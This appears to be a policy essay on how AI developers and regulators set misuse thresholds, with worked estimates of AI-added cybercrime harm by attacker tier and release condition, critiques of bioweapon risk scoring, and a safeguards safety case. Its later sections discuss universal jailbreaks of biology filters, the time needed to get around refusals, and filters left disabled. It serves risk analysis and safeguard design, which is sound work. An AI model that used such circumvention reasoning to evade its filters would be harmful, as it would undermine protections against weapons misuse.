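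The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people and addressed attackers more directly. Harm caused by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the person's actions were reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented them. A court applying that test would have had to consider whether the company should have expected people to attempt the attack. This is at least roughly a question about intent, though the test didn't require the court to estimate an intent rate.

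The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to calling for companies to describe an attacker population. It lists the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk that companies should consider. It also calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm. But it requires companies to define their tiers by model capabilities, and adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. A company's tiers can therefore comply with the code without specifying a number of attackers.

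OpenAI's 2026 document follows this pattern. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks and unconventional weapons, and that where practicable it does this with tiers describing what a model can do or help someone do. Such a tier is not enough to estimate probability, because it doesn't include the number of attempts.

In its draft guidance on misuse, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks developers to describe who might misuse a model and how, and to assess the likely harm. The guidance would be a useful template for adding the information missing from the companies' tiers. But it is voluntary, and a developer could follow it by writing a paragraph of description with no numbers.

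### Capability or expected harm

One argument for capability tiers is that a company can test a model before release and repeat the test after changing it, but it can't test the intentions of people who have not yet used it. Intent can also change after release, perhaps because one publicized attack inspires others. An estimate that includes intent would be easy to manipulate. Righetti's range of intent rates for biology PhDs is so wide that a company eager to release a model could cut the calculated risk by 90% by choosing a rate near the bottom.

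Measurement is a limited advantage. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private tests, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic says it can't yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and its trouble with Opus 4.7 concerned capability, not intent. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a model's classification depends partly on how uncertain the testers are.

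Defenders of capability tiers also point out that nobody can recall open weights, so waiting to see who attacks could be disastrous. An expected-harm estimate can take this into account, whereas a capability test gives the same result whether a company hosts the model or releases its weights. Suppose a company thinks a model will add $10 million of harm a year, but sees a 5% chance that there are 100 times as many willing attackers as it believes. If it hosts the model for five years, but would withdraw it after six months if there were that many attackers, the expected harm is $72.5 million. If it releases the weights and people use them for five years, the expected harm is $297.5 million, about four times as much.

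Estimating expected harm can also correct cases where tiers would rank models in the wrong order. A model that falls just short of every tier might add more harm through common fraud than a model that exceeds a cyber tier but is available to only 200 vetted companies. For biological attacks, however, the estimate depends heavily on the intent rate.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a compromise between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Companies would decide how much risk is too much, use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, and that decisions could rely on these more directly if risk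 estimates improve.

Take the 0.6 serious attempts a year among science and engineering graduates, and suppose a regulator will accept at most 0.03 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 33 years. AI may then raise the graduates' chance of success by no more than

$$\frac{0.03}{0.6} = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The company can turn this into a capability threshold and test it without asking anyone about their intentions. But if the true intent rate is ten times higher, the limit falls to half a percentage point, which is too small for a trial the size of the one with 153 novices to detect. If the rate is ten times lower, the limit rises to 50 points.

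The compromise still relies on an uncertain guess about intent, but it lets others see and dispute that guess. Under the same limit on extra attacks, a company that set its threshold at a gain of ten points would be assuming no more than 0.3 serious attempts a year. A threshold that refers only to "novices" and "significant" help also implies some number of attempts, but readers can't tell what it is.

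## A danger threshold calculated from five tiers of attacker

Companies' tiers leave out the number of attempts, which Anterola and colleagues estimate for cyberattacks. They divide the estimated $500 billion in yearly cybercrime losses among five tiers of attacker, from AT1, people with little skill who attack in large numbers, to AT5, hackers working at the level of a national government. The tiers resemble RAND's operational levels, but they describe people who use AI against anyone, while RAND's describe people trying to steal AI models.

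Each tier has two types of attack. The table shows the harm from each type without AI and the effect of giving the public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Tier | Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI (billions) | Extra attempts with AI | Success without AI | Success of extra attempts | Added yearly harm (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
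| AT1 | Phishing and account takeover | $80 | 20% | 10% | 12% | $19.2 |
| AT1 | Common malware | $40 | 15% | 10% | 12% | $7.2 |
| AT2 | Business email compromise | $85 | 15% | 17% | 20% | $15.0 |
| AT2 | Ransomware, smaller companies | $55 | 10% | 20% | 30% | $8.25 |
| AT3 | Ransomware or network takeover, large companies | $100 | 10% | 50% | 60% | $12.0 |
| AT3 | Data theft and extortion, large companies | $50 | 10% | 50% | 60% | $6.0 |
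| AT4 | Unknown flaws used on well-defended targets | $25 | 5% | 20% | 1% | $0.06 |
| AT4 | Attacks through a shared supplier | $35 | 5% | 10% | 1% | $0.18 |
| AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure | $18 | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | $0.01 |
| AT5 | National-scale compromise | $12 | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | under $0.01 |

In the first row, criminals make 80 million attempts a year. One in ten succeeds, at an average cost of $10,000, so the harm without AI is $80 billion. With AI there are 20% more attempts, and 12% of the extra ones succeed:

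$$80 \text{ million} \times 0.20 \times 0.12 \times \$10{,}000 = \$19.2 \text{ billion}$$

The ten rows total $67.9 billion of extra harm a year, including $49.65 billion from AT1 and AT2. The two highest tiers add only about $0.25 billion because Anterola and colleagues assume that most newcomers who try the hardest attacks because of AI would fail.

### Who keeps access

To compare release conditions, they multiply each tier's added harm by a number that is 1 for public access.

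| Release condition | AT1 | AT3 | AT5 | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Each multiplier combines the share of attackers who can get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work, how often they escape detection, and the effect of leaks. Vetting changes the mix of attackers as well as their number. Anterola and colleagues assume that it keeps out 99% of AT1 but almost nobody in AT5, since a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate company. AT1's share of the added harm falls from 39% under public access to 8% under vetting, while AT3's rises from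 27% to about half.

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the figure in California's SB 53. To stay below it, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to

$$\frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{\$67.9 \text{ billion}} \approx 1.5\%$$

of what they would have if the model were public. If the $500 billion is wrong, the limit changes in proportion. The 90% interval for worldwide losses runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which gives limits from about 7% down to 0.7%.

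The authors say their multipliers are guesses. Vetted access meets the limit in their table, but it would fail if the multipliers were a little over three times too low. An error that large is plausible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) described exemptions from its biology filters for a life sciences company, government users with security clearances and a few hundred other people. Later that year, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had also been off for contractors for eleven months. An auditor who relied on the company's list of exemptions could have badly underestimated access, though this doesn't mean any contractor misused the models.

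Real releases don't always fit one of the five rows. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, so one model can need very different multipliers for different subjects. The multipliers also ignore the open-weight models that attackers could use instead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking in 2025, and that the gap then narrowed.

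### A guess of 14%

The ten rows look more detailed than they are. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers in them so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion, and dividing each row's added harm by its original harm shows how little those numbers matter:

$$\text{added harm} = \text{harm without AI} \times \text{extra attempts} \times \frac{\text{success of extra attempts}}{\text{success without AI}}$$

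For phishing this is $80 billion × 0.20 × 1.2, again $19.2 billion. The 80 million attempts and the $10,000 cancel out, so the answer would be the same if the true figures were 8 million and $100,000. The calculation amounts to a guess that AI adds about 14% to the cost of cybercrime, based mostly on guesses that it increases attempts by 10% to 20%.

Some rows are hard to reconcile with recorded attacks and payments. The last row implies 12 attempts a year to compromise a whole country, of which 1.2 succeed and cost $10 billion each. That would be an attack as costly as NotPetya every ten months. The row for smaller companies implies 100,000 successful ransomware attacks a year. At SaferAI's average ransom of $165,000 per success, ransoms would total $16.5 billion a year, about 20 times the payments recorded for 2024. Some payments go unrecorded, but probably not enough to explain that gap.

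None of this brings public access under the $1 billion limit, which is only 0.2% of $500 billion. Even if cybercrime cost only the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, a 14% increase would be $2.3 billion. Such a low limit is also a poor way to tell dangerous models from ordinary ones, because almost any popular technology that helps criminals slightly, such as good translation software, could raise cybercrime by 0.2%.

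The calculation also leaves out two effects that could be larger than the ones it includes. It applies the higher chance of success only to the extra attempts, so the criminals already making 80 million attempts do not become more successful. If they improved as much as the newcomers, and the same happened in the other AT1 to AT3 rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion. SaferAI's ransomware model, by contrast, gives existing gangs a large increase in success.

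Anterola and colleagues also omit defense, setting it to zero. They test the effect of this by canceling up to three-quarters of the harm that AI adds in the two lowest tiers, AT1 and AT2, which lowers the total added harm from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Canceling all the added harm in those two tiers would still leave about $18 billion from the higher tiers. But defenders can also use AI against existing crime. AT1 and AT2 cause $260 billion of harm without AI, and cutting that by 26% would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Public access could therefore reduce harm overall, a possibility their test doesn't allow for.

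### A yearly total and a single disaster

SB 53's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is the sum of millions of crimes over a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a reference point. In their table, only the AT5 attacks have an average cost above $1 billion, and AI adds about 0.0026 successful ones a year, or one every 380 years. Some attacks through a shared supplier would also exceed $1 billion, since their average is $500 million. Based on these numbers, a regulator worried about total losses would want the model off the market, even though it would seem nearly harmless to one worried about disasters.

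Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions skeptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a reasonable reply to predictions of catastrophe, but it is little evidence against the dollar estimate. The table's figure for a model like GPT-5.5 under public access is $55.9 billion, which would mean about 11% more cybercrime, most of it ordinary fraud.

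### A trigger without dollars

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on a simulated attack rather than on the dollar figure. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network from start to finish, with a fixed amount of computing. No model before 2026 had done so. They propose higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets, and note that AI agents had already found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Following Koessler and colleagues, they want the thresholds to inform companies' tiers and the release decision to rest on a fuller assessment.

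This trigger is much easier to audit than an estimate of worldwide crime. It would also have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike in April 2026. At that time, OpenAI's cyber tier required safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had no such tier for Mythos Preview, which did better on the test.

The statistical rule, however, still lets a model reach the threshold through one lucky run. Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single completed attack meets that requirement. The chance of reaching the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 2% of the time has an 18% chance of reaching it in ten runs and an 87% chance in 100.

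The test is also easier than a real attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, but the simulated network was small and undefended, and the AI started with access to it. Anterola and colleagues use this 60% as the success rate for extra attacks on large companies. Elsewhere in their paper, they multiply the chances of the separate steps and get 8.4% for the same quantity, and they do not resolve the contradiction. Using 8.4% would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

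A more awkward problem is that a weaker model can exceed the dollar limit without setting off the trigger. The table gives $49.9 billion of added harm, nearly 50 times the limit, for a model that never completes the simulated attack. The low tiers of attacker don't need that ability, and most of the estimated harm comes from fraud rather than the skilled intrusion that the trigger detects. The $49.9 billion figure is probably too high, since it assumes that the weaker model helps with phishing as much as Mythos Preview does.

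### When computing power sets the number of attacks

The table assumes that AI adds at most 20% to the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues warn that this limit could be far too low once agents carry out whole attacks by themselves, because the volume of attempts might then depend on computing power instead of the number of attackers.

The change could be abrupt. An attacker whose AI does 80% of the work can run five times as many attacks in the same hours. At 90% he can run ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times as many. At 100%, his own time no longer limits him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a case from November 2025 in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion and people made only the critical decisions. At that time, nobody had reported an AI carrying out a complete attack in the real world, partly because the systems lost track of what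 they were doing and couldn't recover from simple errors. The completed 32-step simulations suggest that these problems are becoming less of an obstacle.

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each make 200 attempts a year by hand. If an agent can make an attempt for $5 of computing, one newcomer with $1 million can make another 200,000 attempts and double the total. A modeler who counted people would record an increase of 0.1%. Under full automation, a better version of the population equation would replace people and attempts per person with

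$$\text{attempts} = \frac{\text{attackers' spending on computing}}{\text{cost per attempt}}$$

Intent would still matter, but the intentions of a few people with money could matter more than those of thousands without it. Tiers based on skill would become even less useful. In its study of banned hacking accounts, Anthropic concluded that "orchestration", how well attackers coordinate AI tools, now sets high-risk attackers apart. Someone who belongs in AT1 by skill might cause as much harm as a group in AT3.

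Computing can't multiply harm without limit. If phishing attempts rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the first row alone would add $864 billion, more than the current cost of all cybercrime. But victims would run out of money or stop trusting messages, and one fix could stop 200,000 attempts using the same trick. The chance of success and the harm per success would therefore fall as the number of attempts grew, and a model that kept them fixed would exaggerate the danger.

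### Biology with and without a number

Anterola and colleagues do not estimate the harm from biological attacks. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the harm is hypothetical. Better interviews with experts could narrow the estimates, but there would be no way to check them. There is also no test that is hard enough for current models, accepted by several companies and broad enough to cover a whole attack. In Anthropic's own planning trials, people helped by one model scored 1.82 times as high as people without AI, and people helped by the next model scored 1.97 times as high. A later model seemed slightly less helpful, but that could be noise, because the samples were small and there are no published confidence intervals.

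They contrast this with cybercrime, where they say every term is based on observed frequencies. That is true of cybercrime as a field, but not of the terms in their ten rows.

They describe what a future trigger might look like instead of giving a number. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and the trigger would apply if, for example, AI doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least one simulation in ten. The gains would have to come at the stages where attackers now fail, since AI already helps with planning almost as much as it can. But without knowing the number of attempts, nobody could convert a doubling into expected harm, the quantity they set out to use.

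Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, estimated yearly casualties from AI-assisted attacks. They took instructions written by an open-weight model with reduced safeguards and used similar test questions to estimate the chance that each step was right. They multiplied these chances together, then by the average casualties in past attacks with the same weapon. They assumed 30 attempts a year, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, and got 568 casualties a year for a chemical weapon and 17.5 for a biological one.

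The intent rate is the weakest part. It assumes that every mass murderer would switch to the weapon in question, and it counts the same 30 people again for the next weapon. Righetti's rates imply only 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide to cause an epidemic. The casualty figures are doubtful too. The five past chemical attacks killed at least 1,875 people, but Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo killed 13. Most of the deaths therefore probably came from attacks by governments, which have resources that a novice with a chatbot wouldn't have.

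Two specialists with PhDs gave the biological instructions a 16.5% chance of success, while the automated method gave them 1.2%. Using the specialists' figure would raise the yearly score from 17.5 to about 245. Kim and Potluri also state that errors of about 10% in the step estimates change the score by only about 1%, but that is true only if the errors offset one another. If every estimate in a chain of 20 steps were 10% too high, the score would be nearly seven times too high.

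The MOCET paper treats a score above zero as evidence that the model helps attackers. But multiplying probabilities above zero always gives a result above zero, and the paper reports no score for an attacker without AI, so MOCET doesn't measure uplift. The paper describes its scores as order-of-magnitude estimates. The method may be more useful for comparing two versions of a model, since the doubtful casualty and intent figures would be the same for both.

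### How many attackers give up

A company can also try to estimate how many attackers its safeguards would stop. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how this could work in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Theirs treats safeguards as a source of delay. Testers measure how long it takes to get around a model's refusals, filters and account bans. The company adds that time to what an attack would otherwise take, and attackers who aren't willing to spend that long fail.

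Suppose 60 people a year start working on a difficult attack. As in Righetti's model, a third of them are still trying after three months and a twelfth after a year. The attack takes 12 months without AI and three months with a model that has no safeguards, and everyone who keeps trying for long enough succeeds. Five people therefore succeed without AI and 20 with it. If safeguards delay an attacker by six months, the attack takes nine months and 6.7 people succeed. The safeguards thus cut the number of successes that AI adds from 15 to 1.7.

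Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts a year. If news of the AI model doubled the number of people who started, 13.3 would succeed despite the safeguards, and AI would add 8.3 successes instead of 1.7. The calculation would not capture this because it includes only changes in how soon people give up, and a safeguard's effect on who starts could be just as important. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and they intend its assumptions to be conservative. A conservative number of attempts would be the number expected after release.

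Attackers also share techniques. In one simulation, someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attackers need time to finish their projects. The hypothetical company has promised to respond within one month, so the risk stays below the limit. An attacker who needed only a few days of AI help could finish before the company responds.

Anthropic made a real argument of this kind in its February report, which judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It pays hackers up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology filters. It had found no public ones since May 2025, but said that fixing those it learned of privately had taken longer than it hoped. Anthropic says it will monitor the number of potential attackers, but its report doesn't include a count, so readers can't convert "very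 low" into expected harm.

The argument depends heavily on how long attackers need help. Anthropic had earlier predicted that an effective public jailbreak would be available at most one day in every five to ten. At one day in ten, someone who needed the model's help on 60 separate days would take about 600 days to get it. Someone who could get a complete plan in one session would wait about ten days on average. Anthropic thinks attackers would need help for weeks or months, but says it isn't confident that a short session would be of little use.
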